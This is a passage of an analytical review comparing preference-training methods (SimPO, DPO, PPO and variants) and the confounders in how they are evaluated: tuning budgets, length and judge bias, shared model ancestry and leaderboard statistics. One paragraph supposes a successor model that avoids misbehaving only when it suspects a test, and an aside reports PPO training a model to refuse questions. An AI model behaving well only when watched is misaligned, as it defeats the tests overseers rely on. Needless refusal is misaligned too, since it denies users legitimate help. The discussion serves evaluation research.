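*ConfPO* (Yoon et al., 2025) modifies SimPO so that the loss counts only tokens to which the model gives a below-average probability. Yoon and colleagues retrained SimPO at its published settings and used the released models for the other baselines, but they searched 18 combinations of $\beta$ and the margin $\gamma$ for ConfPO. ConfPO beat SimPO in all four setups, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on the length-controlled win rate, but the main comparison did not include SimPO at the settings that suited ConfPO. For the two Base models, they also plotted win rate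 against KL divergence at several settings of each method. ConfPO's curve was higher, which is better evidence for the method than the headline scores.

The ConfPO paper's Arena-Hard scores for the older baselines match those in the SimPO paper's main table to the decimal. The retrained SimPO scored lower than the published SimPO in three of the four setups, which accounts for much of ConfPO's lead in those three. On Mistral-Base, ConfPO's 16.9% is 3.1 points above the retrained SimPO and 0.3 above the published one. On Llama-3-Instruct, ConfPO scored 0.2 points above the retrained SimPO and 1.0 below the published one.

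Papers that copy baseline scores also copy any errors in them. For CPO (contrastive preference optimization, a loss with an imitation term and no reference policy) on Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues give an Arena-Hard score of 5.8% in their main table and 11.6% in an appendix. Yoon and colleagues print the 5.8% beside a 95% interval of 10.4 to 13.2, which can only belong to the 11.6%. Neither score would change which method wins, but the mistake shows that copied baselines may get little checking.

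Other researchers could not reuse the old results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, extend SimPO by giving each pair its own margin, which depends on how far the policy has already moved from the reference on that pair. They had to re-implement SimPO because updates to the Llama 3 and Mistral chat models meant that the original results no longer applied. There are therefore three measurements of SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO for Mistral-Instruct, all on pairs from Meng's team:

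| Source | DPO | SimPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| Wu and colleagues (AlphaDPO) | 20.3 | 30.2 | 9.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues (ConfPO) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 0.9 |

The lead ranges from less than one point to almost ten, partly because the judge varied. Yoon and colleagues used a different configuration of GPT-4 Turbo, which they chose because it agreed more closely with human raters, and it raised the score of the same released DPO model from 26.8% to 36.1%. It also changed the order of some models. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, was half a point ahead of DPO in the original evaluation and 3.9 points behind in theirs. The lead varies less on Llama-3-Instruct, at 4.4, 3.6 and 5.0 points.

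Papers that introduce a method take claims as well as scores from earlier papers. *MDPO* (2025), which builds on SimPO to improve mathematical reasoning, states as background that SimPO outperforms DPO and other variants "significantly". The SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues supports this for chat benchmarks, but on GSM8K, a math benchmark, it reports SimPO five points behind DPO on Mistral-Instruct, seven behind on Llama-3-Base and less than one point ahead in the other two setups.

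### How many settings each method gets

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier researchers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They searched four learning rates for every method, along with the settings specific to each loss. For DPO these were three values of $\beta$, and for SimPO they were two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$. If they ran every combination in the ranges they list, they tried 12 for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

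| Paper | DPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (SimPO) | 12 | 48 | 48 (SimPO itself) |
| Wu and colleagues (AlphaDPO) | 12 | 96 | 96 |
| Yoon and colleagues (ConfPO) | Released model | 1 | 18 |

Trying more settings gives a method more chances of a lucky score. The best of 48 settings would beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average if all settings were equally good, each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and researchers picked the winner by its benchmark score. A 0.8-point advantage is too small to explain SimPO's leads, which were 3.8 points or more.

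The SimPO paper also compares SimPO with R-DPO, which has two settings of its own and the same number of tuning combinations, 48. SimPO led by 3.6 to 4.8 points. SLiC, the hinge-loss method, had 64 combinations and did worse than DPO in every setup. DPO had a small advantage on Llama-3-Base, where all methods used the sampling temperature chosen to suit DPO.

The number of settings tried matters less than whether the range includes good ones. Two of SimPO's four chosen values of $\gamma$ were at an end of the range searched, so a wider search might have improved its results further. The learning rate alone can change which method scores higher. In a later run of the Llama-3-Instruct setup, with pairs labelled by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, SimPO scored 53.7% at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 44.6% at half that rate. DPO's best score was between the two, at 48.2%.

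Two methods can also be tuned over the same number of settings but different ranges. Wu and colleagues tried beta values from 2 to 8 for SimPO but chose 10 for AlphaDPO in two of their four setups, although Meng and colleagues had themselves used 10 for SimPO on the ArmoRM pairs. AlphaDPO's length-controlled lead over SimPO was 1.0 to 3.1 points. AlphaDPO becomes SimPO when the weight $\alpha$ on its extra term is zero, so a thorough search should never find it much worse, and having an additional setting to tune would probably give it a small lead even if that setting did little.

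Some researchers who introduce a method also tune every method they compare it with. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then trained the starting model again with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference policy. For all methods, they first fixed the learning rate and searched beta or $\gamma$, then fixed the best value and searched the learning rate. This takes far fewer runs than trying every combination, because the numbers of settings add instead of multiplying, but it can miss values that work well only together. The second round of training improved length-controlled win rates by 2.5 points on average across Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models.

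That gain and AlphaDPO's gain over SimPO are both smaller than SimPO's original lead over DPO. Fairer tuning may explain the smaller margins, but the new methods were also compared with stronger baselines. In the AlphaDPO experiments, SimPO still beat DPO by 2.0 to 9.9 points, but it was tuned over eight times as many settings.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "tuned". *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-implemented DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO and searched learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$. The original SimPO paper had searched learning rates for its method only up to $10^{-6}$. The best models in the 2024 paper also combined a new loss term with a new way of choosing the preference pairs, so the headline gain cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

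### Length and the judge

An AI judge's preference for long answers can make one loss look better than another. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a long response has more influence on training than a short one. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and an update raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05. The total log-probability rises by 15 for the chosen response and by 10 for the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. SimPO's loss stays the same because it uses the average log-probability per token, which rises by 0.05 for both responses.

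*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among SimPO's advantages that dividing by length "naturally prevents length bias". But in the experiments by Meng and colleagues, SimPO's AlpacaEval responses were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four setups. Removing length normalization made SimPO's responses even longer on Mistral-Base but slightly shorter on Mistral-Instruct.

The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the question. It is the average predicted chance of winning when the length difference is set to zero. If a model wins half of its comparisons on some type of question and its extra length adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, its corrected win rate on those questions is 45%.

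The correction can shrink a lead or create one:

| Comparison | Difference in response length | Raw lead | Corrected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO, Mistral-Instruct (Meng and colleagues) | +21% | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| SimPO over DPO, Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM pairs (Meng and colleagues) | −11% | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| ConfPO over SimPO, Llama-3-Base (Yoon and colleagues) | +52% | 7.0 | 1.3 |

In the second row, DPO and SimPO both have a raw win rate of 47.5%, and SimPO's whole advantage is that it reaches this rate with shorter answers. Whether that makes it the better method depends on whether users share the judge's preference for longer answers. In the third row, most of ConfPO's largest raw gain disappears once length is controlled for.

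Correction can also change the ranking. With Gemma 2 as the starting model, Wu and colleagues found that DPO had the highest raw win rate, at 66.9%, compared with 66.1% for AlphaDPO and 65.0% for SimPO. After correction, DPO had the lowest win rate of the three, at 70.4%, compared with 73.4% for AlphaDPO and 72.4% for SimPO.

Wu and colleagues also tested SimPO without length normalization, and their result disagrees with the original ablation. On Mistral-Instruct, Meng and colleagues had found that removing normalization lowered the corrected score from 32.1% to 19.1%. Wu and colleagues found that the corrected score barely changed, from 30.2% to 30.5%, while the raw score rose from 32.1% to 38.2%. One possible reason for the disagreement is the choice of beta. Without the division by length, the quantity that beta multiplies is larger by a factor of the response's length, often several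 hundred, so a value that suits SimPO would be far too large. If the original ablation kept beta near 2.5, some of the 13-point drop was due to poor tuning. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that normalization on this model mainly makes answers shorter without making them better or worse.

Correcting for length does not remove the judge's other biases, such as a preference for headings and lists. Arena-Hard offers a style-controlled score to address these. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-Instruct with the ArmoRM pairs, DPO scored 0.3 points higher than SimPO without style control and 2.4 points lower with it.

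### What the design can support

These comparisons are much better controlled than a leaderboard. Within a setup, inventors usually fix the starting model and the preference data, which removes the two confounders most likely to outweigh a difference between losses. Exhaustive tuning also takes a lot of compute. The ranges that Meng and colleagues list for their nine methods come to 244 combinations per setup, or 976 across all four, and each training run used eight H100 GPUs. Few university groups could repeat all those runs with several random seeds, or give every older method as much attention as their own.

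There is good evidence that, for these four starting models and datasets, SimPO earned higher length-controlled win rates than DPO when each used the best settings SimPO's inventors found for it. Three of the four leads exceed four points and the fourth is 3.8, so luck in choosing settings is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The evidence that any one part of the loss is responsible is weaker, because the same change helped one Mistral model and hurt the other. The results don't show an advantage in mathematics, where SimPO often did worse, or over PPO, a comparison left for future work. Controlled tests by researchers who aren't promoting a new method are a better guide to whether the lead holds elsewhere.

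Researchers who introduce a method have little stake in how the older methods rank, so their comparisons of those methods are more impartial. In the SimPO evaluation, six of the seven other alternatives to DPO, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, did not beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in any of the four setups. The seventh, R-DPO, beat it in three, twice by less than a point. KTO's inventors had found it ahead of DPO on several tests, but the SimPO evaluation ran it with a different optimizer from theirs. Even a disinterested ranking can therefore disadvantage a method whose inventors did not do the tuning.

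## Released models: shared ancestry, leaderboard statistics and developers' reports

The papers that introduce a method compare a few models, all trained by one group. Developers have released thousands of others and published scores for them. Averaging across these models isolates the effect of the algorithm only if differences in data, base model and tuning are unrelated to the algorithm and vary independently from model to model. But most released models descend from a small number of ancestors, and developers tend to use particular methods on particular ancestors.

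### A family of reasoning models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 open-weight models built for mathematical reasoning and the checkpoint each started from. All 21 descend from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of models. In the tree below, SFT or RL (reinforcement learning) marks the last stage of each model's training.

```
Qwen2.5
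├── Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B
│   ├── DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (SFT)
│   │   ├── DeepScaleR-1.5B (RL)
│   │   ├── FastCurl-1.5B (RL)
│   │   ├── II-Thought-1.5B (RL)
│   │   ├── Open-RS1, Open-RS2, Open-RS3 (RL)
│   │   ├── STILL-3-1.5B (RL)
│   │   └── MiniMath-R1-1.5B (SFT)
│   └── Oat-Zero-1.5B (RL)
├── Qwen2.5-Math-7B
│   ├── DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (SFT)
│   └── LIMR, Oat-Zero-7B (RL)
├── Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
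│   └── Bespoke-Stratos-7B, s1.1-7B (SFT)
├── Qwen2.5-14B
│   └── DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B (SFT)
├── Qwen2.5-32B
│   └── DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (SFT)
└── Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct
    └── Bespoke-Stratos-32B, LIMO, OpenThinker-32B, s1.1-32B (SFT)
```

Eight of the models started from one checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which is also on the list. If that checkpoint happens to do well on a benchmark, the eight models built from it probably will too, so their scores provide less information than those of eight unrelated models.

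The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would estimate an average score equally precisely. Suppose that $n$ models fall into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, that the scores of two models in the same group have correlation $\rho$, and that different groups are unrelated. If all scores vary equally, then

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{n+\rho\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}.$$

The six main branches of the tree hold 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 models. With a correlation of 0.5 within branches, the 21 models are equivalent to 5.8 independent models, and with a correlation of 0.8, to 4.0. Both figures are too high because they treat the six branches as unrelated, although one company trained all their starting checkpoints. The list therefore covers a single base-model family and gives only one data point on whether a method works across families.

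Shared ancestry helps in comparing siblings. DeepScaleR and FastCurl have the same parent, so the base model cannot explain a difference between them, although data and tuning still can. But the siblings' gains over their parent are not independent, because each gain subtracts the same parent score and any error in it. If every score has a standard error of 5 points, the average of eight gains over one parent has a standard error of 5.3 points, compared with 2.5 points for eight gains over separate parents.

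The choice of method also goes along with model size:

| Parameters | Last stage SFT | Last stage RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 8 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 14 billion | 1 | 0 |
| 32 billion | 5 | 0 |

The SFT models average 18 billion parameters and the RL models 2.6 billion, so a comparison of group averages would favour SFT. No statistical adjustment of this list can show how RL would perform at 32 billion parameters. The labels are also misleading, since seven of the ten RL models started from an SFT checkpoint. For those seven, the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

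The developers also tested their models under different conditions. They averaged scores over between 1 and 64 answers per question, and some cut off responses at 3,000 tokens while others allowed 32,768. Re-running the models under one protocol, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for many of them, removes these differences but doesn't change the models' ancestry.

### Ancestry through training data

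A model also inherits from the models that wrote or labelled its training data, which can belong to other families. Amazon built Rufus-Air on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model, and used no Qwen or DeepSeek base checkpoint. But its SFT data comes from 17 public datasets, which *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports include text from at least a dozen other models, among them DeepSeek-R1, several versions of Qwen3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The developers also used GPT-OSS to screen out problems that model could not solve, and scored the answers in the last stage with a reward model built on Qwen3.

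Inheritance is sometimes visible in a model's answers. In *Research in the Wild*, slides on bringing academic methods into the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, Geng and Lambert (2026) list a data problem that research had not prepared them for, in which models gave their name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

The effect of a teacher's responses on a model depends on the training algorithm as well as on the teacher. Geng and Lambert describe an experiment with Tülu 3 8B, which initially scored 76.0% on GSM8K. SFT on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lowered the score to 70.3%, and responses from a 1-billion-parameter one lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on pairs made from the same two teachers, with the larger model's response as the chosen one, raised the score to 81.5%, higher than either teacher's own score (75.7% and 44.4%). They hypothesize that the gap in quality between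 the two responses matters more than the quality of the better one. Knowing who wrote a model's training data is therefore not enough to correct for the data's influence.

### Judges related to the teacher

Ancestry can bias the scoring as well as the model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour student models trained on their responses. They had three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's responses. The teachers then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

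Their leakage score is calculated for two students and their two teachers, with the teachers acting as judges. For each student, it takes the percentage by which the win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. The score is the average of these two percentages. If each student won 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average win rate would be 50%, and the score would be 20%.

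For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It was 27.9% when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 14B as the student. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, it was close to zero with either student model, so a shared lineage does not always produce a bias. The effect weakens as the relationship between the judge and the data's author becomes more distant:

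| Author of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style but keep their meaning, and the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage.

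Leakage also differed between training methods, at 23.6% for SFT and 5.2% for DPO, but the teachers' role changed along with the loss. In the SFT runs, teachers wrote the responses that students imitated. In the DPO runs, students first learned from human-written examples, and teachers then only judged pairs of responses. The difference in leakage may therefore reflect how much of the teacher's text each student saw. If the loss were responsible instead, comparisons scored by a related judge would favour SFT over DPO.

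When researchers train two methods on the same data and use the same judge, as in the SimPO evaluation, leakage raises both scores and largely cancels out of the comparison, unless models learn the teacher's style more readily under one loss than the other. It does not cancel out when comparing released models that had different teachers. The size of the effect on public leaderboards is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they class as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to separate leakage from other differences between the two rankings.

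### Correcting leaderboard statistics

To correct for shared ancestry, researchers need to know which base model each released model came from. The company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks. Its table has a column for the base model, but the model listed there is usually itself fine-tuned. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) used other columns to identify the original base of 3,360 of 4,576 models.

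They treated the base model as a common cause of all a model's abilities, and studied how scores vary among models that share a base. For each base, they separated this variation into statistically independent sources. They then searched for a single set of three underlying abilities, with a fixed order of influence, that fitted several bases. In the best fit, influence runs from general ability to instruction following to mathematics. This fit holds for the descendants of four bases, two from Llama 3 and 3.1 and two from Qwen2.5. Including Qwen2 7B made the fit worse, and the descendants of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 varied in clearly different ways.

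The arrows in such a structure are causal only if the model's assumptions hold, including that each independent source acts directly on just one ability. Jin and colleagues therefore also intervened by applying SFT directly on IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following, and checking whether scores on hard MATH problems changed.

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after |
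|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 |

Instruction tuning raised mathematics scores by 5 and 3 points on the Qwen models and had almost no effect on the other two. Some of this difference may be noise between training runs, but the pattern agrees with the leaderboard analysis, in which instruction following had a stronger effect on mathematics for Qwen than for Llama. A method tested only on Qwen2.5 could appear to teach mathematics when it mainly teaches the model to follow the requested format. Pooling the four base models in one regression would give an average gain of just under 2 points, which is too low for both Qwen models and too high for the other two.

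Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call the underlying statistical problem pseudo-replication. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and counting each as new evidence makes estimates look more precise than they are. Using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, they estimated how much of the variation in scores is associated with each recorded characteristic. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the contributor who submitted the model for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2% and the type of training and deployment for 1.9%. The contributor's share is a proxy for whatever the leaderboard omits about how people built their models, including their data mixtures, compute and tuning, so it is not a measure of skill.

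The leaderboard does not distinguish between training algorithms. It puts models trained with RLHF, DPO and similar methods in one category, "chat", and has an overlapping category for models that use a chat template or instruction tuning. Hardy and colleagues included both categories in a regression that also controls for model size and contributor. For the part of IFEval scores that general ability does not explain, the coefficients are −0.84 for chat models, −0.86 for models with pretraining only, and 1.82 for the template category. Many preference-trained models probably belong to both categories, so the regression cannot separate the two effects. This is a more plausible explanation of the coefficients than the literal reading, in which preference training does nothing for instruction following and the whole benefit comes from the template.

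Their correction also rearranged the top of the leaderboard. Only one of the models in the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. A model's top ranking is therefore weak evidence for the method used to train it.

Base models also differ in how well their pretraining prepared them for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, which are legitimate and do not involve the test questions themselves. They fitted the scores of 56 base models to

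$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the lead of newer models at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The standard errors are clustered by model family to allow for shared ancestry, so that several sizes of one model do not count as separate confirmations.

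Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task-specific data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models this way, which produced leads of 9 and 22 points. Fine-tuning every model then removed those leads.

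A new method on a newer base could therefore score 19 points higher on GSM8K than an equally effective old method on an older base, at equal pretraining compute. The remedy is harder to apply to preference training, because fine-tuning the finished models on 600,000 mathematics examples would even out their preparation but could also overwrite the algorithm's effect. Researchers would have to equalize the base models before applying the algorithms.

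General capability is a confounder for safety scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) summarized each model's results on ordinary benchmarks as a single capability score and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with it. One number can summarize capability because a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports for 39 benchmarks. On safety benchmarks that correlate with capability, a gain from a more capable base model can be mistaken for a gain from alignment training. Subtracting the part of the safety score that capability predicts is a reasonable correction, but it removes too much if alignment training also raised the capability score.

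Several confounders remain after these corrections. A regression can adjust for size, compute and base model where they are recorded, but public tables do not show how many settings a developer tried, which runs it abandoned, or why it chose one algorithm over another. A laboratory with the compute for PPO may also have the staff to clean its data. Controlling for the laboratory does not help if each one uses a single method, because the laboratory's effect then cannot be separated from the method's.

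### Scores after each stage of training

Some developers publish a score after each training stage, which shows more than a comparison of finished models can. Rufus-Air went through SFT and then seven more stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. The table gives scores before and after each of the seven later stages, on benchmarks that stage targeted, and the finished model's score.

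| Stage | Benchmark | Before | After | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Coding RL | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.6 | 75.9 | – |
| Instruction-following RL | IFBench (checkable instructions) | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| General agent | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 35.0 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
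| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 38.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

The dash marks a benchmark on which the developers tested the finished model under a different protocol.

Every stage raised the scores it targeted, but some of those scores changed again in other stages. The coding-agent stage added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, or 11 of its 500 issues, but the finished model's score was back at the starting value. The Multi-challenge score rose another 10 points during stages that did not target it. The GPQA score fell from 73.5 after reasoning RL to 67.9 after coding RL, which would cancel the whole gain, and later recovered. Some of this movement is noise, since Chang and colleagues tested the checkpoint after instruction-following RL twice on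 GPQA and got 71.1 and 73.4.

The credit for each training stage also depends on the order of the stages whenever they interact, as with the method and the base model in the two-by-two example. The stages did interact in Rufus-Air, where Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following RL produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning RL checkpoint than directly from the SFT one. They suggest that a model has to reason about a complicated set of constraints before it can satisfy them. The table describes only one of the 5,040 possible orders for the seven stages after SFT.

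The interaction can be strong enough to reverse a ranking. Geng and Lambert report from their work on released models that one SFT checkpoint scored lower than another but was much better after both were trained with DPO. A developer who chose the SFT checkpoint with the higher score would have got the worse final model. Someone who measured DPO's gain on only one checkpoint would have greatly over- or underestimated its gain on the other.

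Stage gains are also a poor guide to the algorithm's effect because the stages differ in much more than their algorithms. Between coding RL and instruction-following RL, Amazon's developers changed the prompts, the reward and the length limit, and switched the policy-gradient method from GSPO to GRPO. For reasoning RL, they write that progress depended more on selecting suitable problems than on the objective. Geng and Lambert give a similar account of Olmo 3, in which they describe fixing DPO by changing the preference data. The developers added weak models to the pool that supplied responses, and used the worst response to each prompt as the rejected one. Both accounts come from people who worked on the pipelines and saw runs that outsiders did not, but neither is a test of one objective against another.

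Rufus-Air, Amazon's model, was trained from the same base model as GLM-4.5-Air, so comparing the two holds the base fixed. On IFBench, Rufus-Air leads GLM-4.5-Air by 43 points, 76.9 to 33.6. Rufus-Air already scored 57.8 after SFT, so more than half of the lead existed before any reinforcement learning. Another 6 points came during reasoning and coding RL, which did not target instruction following, and 14 came from the RL stage that did. On AIME 2026, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the two finished models score almost the same, 86.7 and 86.5. The base model therefore cannot explain the lead on IFBench, but the two recipes still differ in data, rewards, compute and algorithms.

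Chang and colleagues did isolate one algorithmic choice, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In the search-agent stage, the rewards came from an AI judge that gave partial credit and sometimes graded the same answer differently. If one answer in a group of 16 beats the rest and the others tie, the division gives it a credit of 3.75 whether it leads by 1 point or by a tenth of a point, so a small grading error can count as much as a real success. They ran this stage with and without the division, changing nothing else. The version without it scored higher at every matched evaluation, with pass rates of 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7%. The lead of about six points comes from a single task, but it is better evidence about an algorithm than the larger gains in the table.

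### Successive versions of a model

A comparison between successive versions of one developer's model is harder to interpret than a stage-by-stage report because it leaves out the intermediate checkpoints. A hypothetical comparison might show only that one model misbehaves in 40% of test scenarios and its successor in 4%.

Such a fall would be too large to be noise unless the test had very few scenarios, but it would not show what caused it, because a developer may change the base model, data, algorithms and safeguards together between versions. A similarly low rate for another of the developer's new models would not independently confirm that a particular training method worked, because the two models may share much of their data and training.

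Awareness of tests could in principle explain the whole improvement. If the successor never misbehaved when it suspected a test, and otherwise behaved just as the older model did, then suspecting a test in 90% of scenarios would lower the rate of misbehaviour from 40% to 4%. Its behaviour outside tests could be no better than before.

An overall risk rating reflects the training method even less directly. Risk depends on a model's capabilities as well as its tendencies, so two models with very different alignment training could receive the same low rating. A more capable successor could be rated riskier even if its alignment training is just as good.

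## PPO against DPO with model and data held fixed

Researchers can remove most of the confounding in comparisons of released models by training two copies of one starting model on the same preference pairs, one with PPO and the other with DPO. Several groups did this in 2024 and 2025 but disagree about which algorithm is better.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that DPO models often had the best results on academic benchmarks, even though ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, a reward-based method. They argued that DPO's objective has a weakness and that academic researchers had been running PPO with poor settings.

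### Responses outside the data

DPO's supposed weakness is the coverage problem from the theory above, in which the DPO loss does not control responses missing from the preference pairs. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. In their counterexample, one response appears in no pair and has zero probability under the reference policy. A policy that produces this response 90% of the time can still minimize the DPO loss, whereas PPO's optimal policy never produces it.

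The example depends on that probability being exactly zero. A language model gives every response some probability, so any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also optimal for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well. The theorem then no longer distinguishes the two methods, and any difference between them depends on which of the many solutions training finds. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the data did not include it. The reward model overrated such responses too, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

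Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The table gives the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score from a reward model, relative to an existing chatbot.

| Starting model and data | Safe, DPO | Safe, PPO | Helpful, DPO | Helpful, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT, all pairs | 55.4% | 99.5% | −4.19 | 1.69 |
| Extra SFT on safe responses, all pairs | 71.8% | 99.6% | −1.62 | 4.47 |
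| No pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 92.6% | 2.46 | 5.88 |
| No pairs with two unsafe or two safe responses | 95.8% | 94.9% | −2.86 | −8.04 |

DPO improved greatly when the starting model had already seen responses like those in the pairs, as the argument predicts, while PPO was already close to 100% safe. In the last row, where only safe-against-unsafe pairs remained, DPO did better on both measures, which contradicts the paper's statement that PPO consistently outperforms DPO. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model then learned only about safety, so PPO taught the model to refuse questions. In the two filtered rows, PPO also seems to have started from the general SFT model and DPO from the safer one, so the differences may not come from the algorithms alone.

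### The settings PPO needed

Three changes to a basic PPO setup made a large difference on programming problems. Advantage normalization puts the gap between actual and expected reward on a common scale within each batch. Increasing the batch size from 64 responses to 512 makes each update less noisy. A moving reference policy slowly follows the model during training. Each row of the table below adds one change to the row above.

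| Training | Dialogue (reward score) | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With a larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The APPS column gives the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests column gives the share solved within a thousand. Someone who tested only basic PPO would have concluded that PPO makes a programming model much worse. The changes to PPO hardly mattered on dialogue, where even the basic version scored well above DPO's 0.611. The moving reference also changes the objective. The penalty no longer ties the model to its starting point, so the proof that PPO and DPO share an optimum does not cover this version.

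The dialogue task used HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. An independent reward model scored PPO at 0.718 and iterative DPO at 0.678. When GPT-4 compared PPO with ordinary DPO on 100 prompts, it chose PPO's answer on 42 and DPO's on 30, and was inconsistent on the rest. PPO's lead of 12 prompts has a standard error of about 8, so this test alone does not establish a difference. Human raters gave a similar split of 45% to 29%, though they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

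The programming results favor PPO much more strongly, though DPO's score seems to reflect a failed run more than the limit of the method. On CodeContests, under a stricter rule that allows ten submissions, PPO raised Code Llama 34B from 15.2% to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2% and DPO lowered it to zero. The DPO model was writing meaningless fragments after one pass through the data. Xu and colleagues trained PPO for 16 passes and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. For DPO, they varied the batch size and, on two other tasks, beta, but used only one learning rate. PPO's reward also came directly from the test cases, so the two methods did not learn from the same preference data on these tasks. PPO's 22.4% was a record in 2024, ahead of AlphaCode's 16.4%, but is now only of historical interest.

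### Fourteen datasets and five matched pairs

Ivison and colleagues made a broader comparison in the same year. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Their overall score averages six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8 overall.

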